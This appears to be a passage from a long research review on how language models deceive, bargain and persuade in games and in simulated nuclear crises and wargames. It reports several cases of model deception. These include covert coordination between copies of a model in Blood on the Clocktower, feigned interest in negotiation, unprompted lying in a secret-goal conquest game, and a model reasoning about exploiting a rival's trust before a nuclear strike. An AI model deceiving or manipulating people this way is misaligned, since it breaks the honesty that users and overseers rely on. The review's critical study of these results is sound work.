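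GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, came first. It was about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The Elo formula turns this gap into a predicted win rate:

1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.084) ≈ 0.92

GPT-6 Astra should therefore win about 92% of games between the two. This is probably a prediction from all the results, not a count of their games against each other, because 386 games spread over many pairs of models leave few for each pair.

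In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, called Harper, and a minion, called Alex, carried out this plan:

1. Harper claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil.
2. Alex was the Baron, a minion whose power works even after death. Alex privately told Harper to accuse him, writing, "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."
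3. Harper accused Alex, and the good players executed him.
4. A good player really was the Undertaker, who learns the roles of executed players. The Undertaker announced that Alex had been the Baron, and concluded that Harper's information was real.
5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table and went on killing good players until evil won.

Everything the Undertaker said about Alex was true, but the good players were wrong to treat it as proof that Harper was honest, because a Demon also knows who the minions are. How much they should have trusted Harper depends on how often evil players sacrifice each other.

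Suppose the good players first thought there was a 75% chance that Harper was good. A real Investigator would name an evil player half the time, and a lying Demon would name one 10% of the time. The accusation of Alex then multiplies the odds that Harper is good by five (0.5/0.1), from 3 to 1 to 15 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. But if a Demon would name a teammate half the time, the Undertaker's news leaves the odds at 3 to 1. The good players might learn to expect this trick over repeated games.

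For the plan to work, two copies of the model had to agree in secret, and Alex had to anticipate what a player he could not identify would later find out. This is far more sophisticated than the vague denials in Among Us. But Patel chose the game because it was striking, so it shows that GPT-6 Astra can play this way, but not how often it does.

### What a win rate measures

Patel's headline ranking combines skill at catching liars with skill at lying. If GPT-6 Astra plays each side equally often, it could reach 92% by winning 99% of its games as good and 85% as evil, or the reverse. It would stand out mainly for catching liars in the first case and for lying in the second.

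In *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a blog post about Patel's results, Blanco (2026) writes that OpenAI's advantage is in the good role. Its models are more skeptical of a single piece of evidence, while they and Anthropic's models lie almost equally well. If this second-hand account is right, the benchmark's name is a little misleading, because the leading models differ more in detecting lies than in telling them.

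A separate leaderboard, Clocktower Radio, shows that models with similar ratings can still differ a lot. The top two models in a May 2026 version had nearly the same rating.

| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% | 26 |

MiMo seems much better at detecting lies than at lying, while Kimi seems equally good at both. With so few matches, though, this difference between the models could be due to chance.

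Imbalance between the sides can also distort comparisons between models. When GPT-4o played Werewolf against itself, the werewolves won 72% of the games, which is equivalent to an advantage of 400 × log₁₀(0.72/0.28), or about 164 Elo points. A model that played werewolf more often would look stronger than it was. Clocktower Radio avoids this by playing mirrored games, in which the models swap sides, and Foaster rates models separately by role.

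A rating system can take account of both the role and the balance:

P(good wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E − G − b)/400))

Here G is one model's rating on the good side, E is the other model's rating on the evil side, and b is the advantage that the rules give the good side. In the GPT-4o games, b would be −164 if GPT-4o were equally skilled in both roles.

Small changes to the rules can change b a great deal. In the earlier example with seven players and removals by lot, the village won 8% of games. With one extra villager, it wins about 23%, because it can survive more mistakes. He and colleagues used eight players and gave one of them the witch's powers, and their good teams won 55% to 90% of games. In the Among Us experiment, impostors won more often, especially when there were more of them. So a 60% win rate for a village could be excellent in one game and mediocre in another.

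Even separate ratings don't measure lying alone, because an evil team also has to choose whom to kill, guess who has dangerous powers and coordinate its votes. Its success also depends on how gullible the opposing team is. When one model plays a whole team, as in Patel's games, good players might recognize their own style in each other's messages.

### Comparing models with human winners

Song and colleagues tried to measure individual decisions instead of wins. They collected more than 80 games from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf show, and picked out decisive moments involving the best player on the winning side. A model receives the information this player had at the time and answers a multiple-choice question about what to do. The questions cover roles, strategy, deception, persuasion and the risks of different actions. A second test compares the model's votes with the player's.

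About half of the models scored below 0.50, with clear weaknesses in deception and in weighing alternatives. The published example has nine options, so random guessing on questions like it would score about 0.11. A score just under 0.50 therefore shows considerable skill, although a model with that score still chose differently from the human player more than half the time.

This method doesn't penalize a model for its teammates' mistakes, but it treats a winner's choice as the only correct one. Players can win despite a poor decision, and a position may have several good moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped write the questions and the wrong answers, which might favor models that reason in a similar way. The test dates from 2025, so it provides little evidence about the models in Patel's ranking.

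### Games with people

Two of these teams also had people play with their agents. Zhang, Yao and colleagues recruited 16 volunteers, ten of whom had played Werewolf before, and had each volunteer play five games with four AI agents drawn from a pool. The volunteers spoke on camera, and software turned their words, expressions and gestures into text. In some games, the agents answered through animated faces.

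| Player | Win rate | Votes from the human player per game |
|---|---|---|
| CaM-Wolf | 46.8% | 0.05 |
| People | 45.2% | – |
| Best other trained agent | 42.9% | 0.08 |
| Agent with a simple prompt | 20.0% | 0.88 |

CaM-Wolf and the volunteers did about equally well. Nobody won as many as half their games, probably because the werewolves, who are a minority at the table, won most games. People rarely voted against CaM-Wolf and nearly always voted against the agent with a simple prompt. The voting figures combine games in which an agent was innocent with games in which it was a werewolf, so they show that CaM-Wolf seemed trustworthy but not how often it lied without being caught.

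The volunteers were also mostly casual players, and each played with programs rather than other people. The agent's success with these volunteers is weak evidence of how it would do among experienced players who talk mainly to each other.

He and colleagues put one person at a table with seven models and reported results separately by the person's team. The good team won seven of ten games when it included a person, compared with 18 of 20 in similar games without people. The werewolves won eight of ten with a person on their team, compared with nine of 20 without. The authors see the same general pattern as in games between models. The figures could also mean that people are better at deceiving models than at detecting their deception, but ten games of each kind are too few to tell.

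Patel's benchmark had no human players, so it can't show whether the plan that fooled Claude Opus 5.5 would also fool regular Blood on the Clocktower players who have seen a Demon sacrifice a minion before.

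## Bargaining and alliance games beyond Diplomacy

Unlike hidden-role games, where the rules decide who is on whose side, bargaining games give both sides reasons to cooperate and compete. Both get nothing without a deal, but each wants the larger share. Diplomacy has this tension too, but its outcomes also depend on tactics on the board, which makes it hard to tell a good negotiator from a good tactician. Simpler games can show more directly what a player gained by talking.

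### Dividing books, hats and balls

Mike Lewis, who later worked on CICERO, led an early bargaining experiment at Facebook. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small neural networks to negotiate with a partner by chat over how to divide books, hats and balls.

The two players see the same five to seven items, but each has private values for them that add up to 10 for the whole set. Some items are worth something to both players, so they can't both score 10. After negotiating, each player separately records the deal. Both score zero if the records differ or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

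The team collected 5,808 of these conversations between people and trained a network to imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. To make it aim for points, the team tried both self-play, with the score as the reward, and planning by simulated dialogue, which they call rollouts. Before each turn, the network writes 10 candidate messages and simulates five ways the conversation could continue after each one, playing both parts. It sends the message with the best average score.

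The network's choice depends on how stubborn its simulated partner is. Suppose that accepting an offer earns 5 points, while demanding more earns 8 if the partner gives in and nothing otherwise. If the simulated partner gives in four times out of five, demanding more earns 6.4 points on average, so the network makes the demand. If the partner gives in only three times out of five, the average falls to 4.8, so the network accepts the offer.

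| Version | Its average score | Average score of its human partners | Conversations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Self-play | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Self-play and rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The version with both methods outscored its human partners but did no better than plain imitation, because people often walked away without a deal. Against the imitation network, it had reached a deal 94.4% of the time and averaged 8.3 points. It had practiced on a partner that usually gave in, so it learned to repeat the same demand, and many people chose to get nothing rather than accept it.

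Some versions also learned to mislead. In one conversation, only the two hats were worth anything to the network, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the worthless books as a supposed compromise. It scored 10 and the person scored 6. The person had also been misleading, saying that the ball was worth nothing when it was worth 2 points. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of such feigned interest but did not count them, so it is unclear how much the tactic helped.

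### Why the networks drifted away from English

During self-play, the team trained only one of the two networks and kept the other fixed, because the networks' language moved away from human language when both were learning. *Deal or no deal*, a Facebook blog post, described them as having developed their own language for negotiating. The reward depended only on who got which items, so the cause was probably the same problem that led CICERO's team to learn language from human games.

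Freezing the partner model kept its side of the conversation in English. The team also trained the learning network on human conversations after every four self-play updates. The network's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and some of that increase may reflect tougher bargaining rather than worse English. The Qwen3 model that Yan and colleagues trained on Diplomacy in 2026 had no such safeguard, and it produced increasingly garbled text.

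### One bargain in numbers

Haggling over a price is simpler still. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to do this as a buyer. The buyer can spend at most B, and the seller can accept no less than C. Neither knows the other's limit. If B is higher than C, the gap between them is the surplus, and the price P determines how they split it. The buyer's score is

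score = (B − P) / |B − C|

One test product has a list price of $70, and the buyer's limit is $56. If the seller's limit is $26, the surplus is $30.

| Price | Buyer gains | Seller gains | Buyer's score | Product of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $56 | $0 | $30 | 0 | 0 |
| $41 | $15 | $15 | 0.50 | 225 |
| $30 | $26 | $4 | 0.87 | 104 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |

The Nash bargaining solution, which DeepMind's contract-signing agents used in Diplomacy, would be $41, the price at which the product of the buyer's and seller's gains is highest. The buyer's score ignores the seller's gain, so training pushes the price toward $26, limited only by the risk of losing the deal. A buyer that gets the item for $30 half the time and otherwise makes no deal averages a score of 0.43, less than one that always pays $41.

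Sometimes the seller's limit is above the buyer's. If the seller's limit were $63 here, buying at that price would score (56 − 63)/7, or −1, so the buyer should walk away. Any offer above the buyer's limit also ends the conversation with a score of −1. A program can check all of this from the prices, without anyone judging how well the buyer argued.

### What the trained buyer learned

Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 802 products. A copy of the model without this training played the seller, and the software blocked any sale below the seller's limit.

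The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. After 12 to 20 rounds of training, its offers were so low that sellers often refused to deal. It then raised its offers a little, and more deals went through. From round 30 to round 60 it lowered them again, but it talked for longer and still closed about 90% of deals.

With the $56 limit, the untrained model opened at $50 and offered its entire budget on the next turn. The trained model opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and told the seller, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted, although the model could have offered $26 more.

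On 128 new products, the trained buyer scored 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4, the best untrained model. Both closed about 92% of the possible deals, but the trained buyer scored higher because it took about 84% of the surplus per deal, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4.

The trained buyer gained less when GPT-5.4 was the seller, scoring 0.41, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 as the buyer against the same seller. But the trained buyer closed only 75% of deals, compared with GPT-5.4's 91%, so its tougher style also prevented deals that would have helped both sides.

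Liu and colleagues attribute the prices the buyer reached in the last phase of training to persuasion, but low openings and slow concessions might have produced the same prices without any arguments. Restricting the trained buyer to bare offers would show how much its words contributed. The study had no human participants, and the 2017 experiment suggests that people might walk away from such a buyer more often than models do.

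Negotiators can also reach agreements that turn out to be worth little. In *TradeWar*, a simulation carries out the agreements that six countries sign, and an exporter may lack the capacity to deliver. A model with a simple prompt reached agreement 75% of the time but scored 57.1 on the benchmark's index of economic health, compared with 68.8 for an agent that learned from the results of its earlier deals.

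### Diplomacy with a reward for disarming

Standard Diplomacy has a fixed total to divide, so players can't all do better at once. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules so that they can. Each winter, players receive one point for every supply center they hold beyond their number of units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and players try only to maximize their own points.

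A player with five centers and five units gets no points that year. Disbanding four units would earn four points a year but leave the player almost defenseless. If all seven players divided the neutral centers peacefully in the first year and then disbanded all their units, six would get five points a year and one would get four.

The researchers measure a group's success by the geometric mean of the players' points per year:

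welfare = (u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇)^(1/7)

Peaceful division scores about 4.84. If any player gets nothing, the group scores zero, however much the others get.

Peace also depends on the threat of retaliation. The researchers proved that, on a simplified board with at least six players, early disarmament can be an equilibrium if the others rearm and take the centers of anyone who cheats. It can fail if everyone disarms two years before the end, because a cheat can then seize undefended centers too late for the victims to retaliate. DeepMind's Learned Deviator exploited the same weakness in standard Diplomacy by waiting until late in the game to break its contracts.

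The main experiments used five ten-year games per model, each played by seven copies of that model. GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare. Claude 2.0 also did better than players giving random orders, but several other models did not. More communication was associated with higher welfare.

Mukobi and colleagues then replaced one GPT-4 player with an exploiter. It played like GPT-4 until the other players had disarmed to a combined ten units or fewer, or until three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained for no-press Diplomacy and conquered its neighbors. Once it held more than ten centers or only two years remained, it disarmed and collected points.

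GPT-4 could cooperate with copies of itself, but a single exploiter was enough to profit from their trust. GPT-4 often failed to defend itself and kept describing the attacker as peaceful long after the attacks had begun. The size of the exploiter's advantage is uncertain because the researchers ran one game for each of five countries and reported the best result.

The experiment had no human players, and its models are now three years old. Prompting a language model to act as the exploiter worked much less well than using the no-press program, but this may not be true of current models.

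### Conquest with secret goals

People did play in the experiments in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The game is a small version of Risk, with four players and 12 territories. Each player's secret goal is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only their own territories and those next to them.

On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages. Players can also place troops on someone else's territory, which gives them something concrete to offer, but nothing forces them to keep a deal. The four regions form only two diagonal pairs, so any two players have either the same goal or goals that don't overlap. Players therefore have a strong reason to find out each other's goals and to lie about their own.

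Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, each against three models. They won 41.5% of the games, compared with 22.0% for an average model given the same starting positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, did about as well as the people, winning 44.6%.

People promised to send troops about 0.06 times per deal, while the average model did so 0.38 times. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the average model kept 70.2%. That difference could easily be due to chance, although O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable than the models. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 77.7%, was clearly more reliable than people.

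Judging by its private reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro also sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the average model. A player in this game can hide a goal and still keep its agreements.

The researchers then changed how one model negotiated in games against other models, using 162 starting positions.

| Change | Games won | p-value against no change |
|---|---|---|
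| None | 22.2% | – |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Told to seek more troops from others | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

Losing the ability to talk nearly halved a model's chances. The other three players could still negotiate, so this measures the effect of being the only player who couldn't.

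The deception prompt raised the share of negotiations with deceptive messages from 21% to 83%, but the share of agreements the model kept fell only from 71% to 62%. Most of the added deception therefore did not involve breaking agreements.

The three helpful prompts contained different instructions but improved results by almost the same amount. Perhaps any prompt that pushes a model to pursue its own interests would help, as aggressive prompts did in Diplomacy. With five comparisons, none of these results would be significant after a strict correction for multiple testing, although three improvements of similar size are unlikely to be luck alone. These prompts were not tested in the games with people, so it is unclear whether a more deceptive model would also beat human players.

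### Bidding and bluffing without conversation

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tested models on an existing card game in which players collect sets of four matching animals. A player's score is the total value of their sets multiplied by the number of sets. Sets of pigs, goats and sheep are worth 650, 350 and 250, so together they score 1,250 × 3, or 3,750. Sets of horses and cows are each worth more, at 1,000 and 800, but together they score 1,800 × 2, or 3,600.

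Players buy animals at auction or challenge each other for them. A challenger offers money cards face down, and some of them may be worth zero. The other player can accept the money unseen and give up the animal, or make a hidden counteroffer. The higher offer then wins, so a bluff made entirely of zero-value cards loses to any counteroffer that contains money.

The researchers tested seven inexpensive language models and three simple programs with fixed rules across 242 games. In the main set of 98 games, Gemini 3 Flash won 72.9% of those it played. The best simple program ranked above the other six models. It tracked the cards it had seen, estimated how much money its rivals had, and bid just above that amount.

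Successful players mostly spent their money well. The weakest model and the best simple program both made pure bluffs in about a quarter of their offers, so how often a player bluffed is a poor guide to how well it did. Gemini 3 Flash made pure bluffs in 8.8% of its offers and adjusted them to the opponent, using them against players who had run out of money.

Weaker models made basic mistakes. One challenged an opponent when it had no money. DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds in which nobody else was bidding. The researchers set the models to think briefly and gave them a description to read, while the simple programs received exact data. Stronger models with more time might therefore avoid many of these errors.

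The game allows no chat, so these results concern bluffing through offers, not persuasion. No humans played, and cooperation had little to do with who won.

### Messages in repeated games

Economists call free, non-binding messages cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested how it affects four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model played ten rounds of simple games against a copy of itself. In half the games, each player wrote one sentence before every round, and both saw the messages before choosing.

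One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. A promise to cooperate is hard to believe because a player can gain by breaking it. In another game, the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation pays 5 each and taking advantage of a cooperative partner pays only 3, so a promise to cooperate is much more credible.

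Messages reduced the share of rounds in which players switched between their two options from 63.8% to 18.9%. Depending on the game, messages also raised mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points and each player's earnings by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round.

Individual models varied widely around this average. Without messages, Qwen and Granite switched more than 90% of the time, often in step with each other, which looks more like a mechanical habit than a strategy. Messages largely stopped this in both models, but reduced switching by only 14.5 points in Gemma and 8.3 in Falcon.

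The models probably had not learned to trust each other. If they had been judging whether a promise was credible, messages should have reduced switching more in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But messages reduced it by 38.7 points in the Stag Hunt and 45.8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also reduced it by 43.5 points in a game where players needed no reassurance because cooperating is always the better choice.

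Lorè and colleagues also replayed recorded decisions with different text in place of the partner's message. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points and unrelated text by 7.4. For Falcon, the two reductions were similar, at 4.4 and 4.8 points. Some of the benefit therefore came from having any text in the prompt. Similarly, copies of CICERO did about as well with random messages as with sensible ones.

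## Whether skill in these games carries over to negotiation and conflict outside them

Some researchers expect the skills that models show in games to matter elsewhere. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had models play rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he argues that deception, reputation management and a readiness to take risks matter wherever people use AI for high-stakes work.

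To do well in a game of negotiation, a player has to work out what others want and believe, influence what they do, and sometimes hide its own plans. These skills aren't specific to Diplomacy, which is a reason to expect them to carry over to negotiation and conflict outside games. The case for this is stronger for general models than for CICERO, which Meta trained solely to play Diplomacy. GPT-6 Astra, for example, sacrificed a teammate to win at Blood on the Clocktower, and people also use it for ordinary work.

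But the argument combines three claims that need different evidence: that models can deceive when a game calls for it, that they tend to deceive when nobody has asked them to, and that they persuade people better than other people do. A model could lie skillfully in Werewolf and still be honest as an assistant, or it could be very persuasive without deceiving anyone.

### What games provide and life does not

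Diplomacy's rules settle every attack, and all the players see the orders afterwards, whereas two companies arguing over a late delivery may disagree about what happened, what the contract meant and who should decide. Diplomacy players also know how they will be scored. Someone selling a house may care about the price, a quick sale and who will live there, but may not know how much each matters until an offer arrives.

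People in a real dispute have more options than Diplomacy's short list of legal orders for each unit. They can hire a lawyer, find another buyer, go to the press or wait. Diplomacy players have also all agreed to a game in which players lie, whereas a false statement in a business deal can lead to a court case.

Most games also end for good. Suppose a supplier earns $10,000 from each order and could make an extra $30,000 by cheating a customer, who would then leave. If p is the chance that each order leads to another, the future profit at risk is

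p/(1 − p) × $10,000

With p = 0.9 this is $90,000, so cheating is a bad idea. Cheating is worthwhile only if p is below 0.75. On the last turn of a game p is zero, so any gain from cheating is worth taking.

A model that can deceive Diplomacy players might deceive people outside the game even more easily. Players expect lies and watch for them, but most people dealing with a shop or an employer do not.

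There is little direct evidence that skill in these games transfers, even from one game to another. Nobody has shown that training on Werewolf improves a model's play at Avalon. The bargaining network that Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017 did much worse against people than against another network, even in the same game.

### Words and deeds in simulated nuclear crises

Current models can deceive when a game rewards it, as GPT-6 Astra did in Blood on the Clocktower. In the conquest game that O'Neill and colleagues studied, a simple prompt made a model deceive far more often.

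In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) looked for deception in a setting closer to international politics. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and the rival's credibility, then predicted the rival's next action. It then chose a public signal declaring what its country intended to do, and an action, which could differ from the signal. Neither side saw the other's decision before making its own.

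The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions, but Payne gave each action a number from −95 to 1000. A signal and an action matched if they were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action more aggressive | Action less aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
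| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.2's actions differed from its stated intentions about a quarter of the time, Claude's slightly more often, and Gemini's half the time.

This is a rough measure of honesty because the numbers are unevenly spaced. A country that says it will make border incursions (50) and then strikes deep inside enemy territory (90) counts as having kept its word, while one that says it will deploy tactical nuclear weapons (175) and instead sets off a test explosion (250) counts as having broken it.

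Payne found that Claude matched its signals in 84% of its actions below 200 points but only 27% of those between 200 and 500, and concluded that Claude built trust at low stakes in order to exploit it later. The spacing of the actions affects this result, because above 200 points, choosing the next action up from the one it signaled is nearly always enough to count as a mismatch. Sorting turns by the action Claude took also tends to put the turns on which it exceeded its signal into the higher groups.

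Claude's private reasoning is better evidence of an intention to deceive. Before one nuclear attack, Claude wrote that the rival probably expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

False signals may not have fooled the rival models, because each model received its rival's signal only on the next turn, when it could also see the rival's move. A false signal could change a country's reputation, but it came too late to mislead the rival about the move it described.

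Accidents also complicate the figures. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three steps. In Payne's main example of GPT-5.2 exploiting a reputation for restraint, the model signaled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised the action to 1000, all-out nuclear war. If the match rates are based on final actions, they count some accidents as failures by the model to do what it signaled.

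Conditional threats could have more effect, because the rival read them before its next move. Rivals de-escalated after 77 of 285 such threats (27%), but the threats' effect is hard to judge without knowing how often rivals would have de-escalated anyway.

### Whether models deceive unasked

Payne describes the deception as spontaneous. Nobody instructed the models to lie, but the setup made lying an obvious option. Each model chose a signal and an action separately, and could see how well its rival's recent signals had matched the rival's actions. The model playing one of the two countries was also told that its leader was cunning and unpredictable, and a person given that part would probably bluff too.

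The rules also rewarded aggression, since the side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory. This may help explain why no model chose any of the eight available concessions. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautioned that the scenarios were too extreme for the findings to be extrapolated to the real world.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a similar crisis but let the models set their own aims and describe moves in their own words. The two countries avoided war, and did so again in a second version where one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war broke out only in a third version, in which League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

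They ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that the freeform moves might also explain why their results differed from Payne's. Although their experiment was about escalation rather than lying, it suggests caution about both, since behavior that looks like part of a model's character may come largely from the objective it was given.

GPT-5.2's behavior also varied widely within Payne's games. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, and its average action rose from 78 to 200. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, including the survival of the government, so the deadline may not have been the only cause of the change.

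In a simulated conflict between fictional nations, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that a model could be less aggressive when prompted in a language other than English. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) points out that an answer that reflects a stable tendency should not change with the way someone asks the question.

The best evidence of unprompted lying in these games comes from O'Neill and colleagues. Models trying to win a game with secret goals sent deceptive messages in about a fifth of their negotiations, without any instruction to deceive. This doesn't show that they would lie while helping someone buy a car. A better test would have a model negotiate for a client with no instruction about honesty, count its false statements, and then repeat the negotiation with an instruction to be truthful.

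### Negotiating with people and persuading them

Experiments outside games do not show that models are generally more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined studies comparing the two and found no significant overall difference (g = 0.02, p = 0.53).

Here g is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If those results follow a bell curve, a value of 0.02 means a random person facing a model would be persuaded more than a random person facing a human about 50.6% of the time. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.08, so the average difference is probably very small in either direction.

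Results vary widely around the average. The choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject together explained about 82% of the variation between studies, though with so few studies, some of that figure may be due to chance. Models are probably more persuasive than people in some settings. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can outperform even people who have an incentive to persuade, which is a demanding comparison because people without an incentive may not try very hard.

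These studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be more persuasive. But changing someone's opinion is different from changing what a rival does, because a rival knows the speaker wants something. In Diplomacy, CICERO's attempts to persuade human players succeeded about half as often as attempts by other humans.

There is less evidence about negotiation with people. In *PieArena* (2026), students on a negotiation course bargained with AI agents by chat. In one exercise, students played sellers against a basic or "pro" version of the agent as the buyer, and reached a deal in 92.1% of 89 sessions. In a take-home hiring assignment, students played the recruiter or the candidate against the pro version, and reached a deal in 92.7% of 55 sessions.

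People seem willing to make deals with a modern agent, whereas many walked away from the 2017 network. But a deal rate doesn't show who got the better terms, and no real sale or job depended on the result. To find out whether models negotiate better than people, researchers would need to have both bargain with the same kind of human opponent for real money.

A model could do well in such a test for reasons other than persuasion. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had models bargain with each other over supply contracts, with and without written messages. Removing the messages hardly changed the average split between buyers and sellers, but it shifted results toward buyers for some of OpenAI's models and toward sellers for some of Google's. The models' habits in making and judging offers therefore mattered even without messages.

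### Whether wargames should rely on language models

The question of transfer matters most for wargames, in which players act as leaders or commanders in an invented conflict. Armed forces use them to train officers and test plans. In an open-ended wargame, players can attempt almost anything, and an umpire decides what happens, a job called adjudication.

*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no wargame run with language models should influence military plans, policy or the handling of a crisis unless it comes with an auditable safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for a wargame might specify which decision the results could inform, why the models' play is realistic enough for that purpose, and where the results stop applying.

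Matlin worries most that a model's text can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Suppose a model playing one country announces a cyberattack on a port, and a model acting as umpire rules that the port will stay closed for a month. If the ruling is unrealistic, the other country may retaliate for damage the attack would not have caused. Matlin calls this escalation through adjudication. Other dangers Matlin lists include a failure of strategic imagination and "role collapse", which presumably means that a model stops acting like the country it represents.

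GPT-6-Sol often gets the result of a Diplomacy turn wrong, but a rules program can correct these mistakes. An open-ended wargame has no such program, so a similar mistake could easily go unnoticed.

Others object to replacing human players at all. In an essay for War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie call games played entirely by models a "category error", because wargames are a way to study how people think under pressure. They accept that such games can teach researchers about models. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that even a model that could copy human decisions would capture how strange people can be.

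The best reply comes from League and Dawson, who point out that wargames with human players are not very reliable either. Organizers can usually afford only a few runs, and they can't control how the players' backgrounds and moods vary. Models can play the same scenario many times with one detail changed. League and Dawson also expect governments to use AI when making real decisions, so wargames without AI would leave part of that process untested.

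The two sides partly agree. Matlin also recommends wargames for stress-testing models that influence decisions, and League and Dawson want researchers to calibrate AI players before relying on them. They differ mainly on how much proof should come first. Matlin's requirement of a safety case would be hard to meet, and critics warn that safety cases can give false assurance. The requirement is also stricter than what is usually asked of wargames with human players, which have influenced policy for decades without a safety case.

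But running a scenario thousands of times shows only what models do, so researchers need human players in the same scenario to learn whether people would do the same. An earlier comparison, described in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found that models could respond more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Military institutions are already trying more limited uses. The U.S. Army War College (2026) uses language models to create scenarios for a teaching game, where instructors can correct a poor one. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) tested a model as the opponent in a NATO crisis in the Arctic. Defense One (2025) published an argument that such uses are fairly sound for familiar subjects, because people can check the results, but riskier for poorly understood ones. However, planners often want a wargame because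 they don't understand a subject well.

Comparing models with people may become easier. In October 2026, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) reported on a Marine Corps tournament between humans and AI. A tournament like this could show where people's and models' decisions differ if each played the same side of the same scenario, though they would still be playing under a game's rules.
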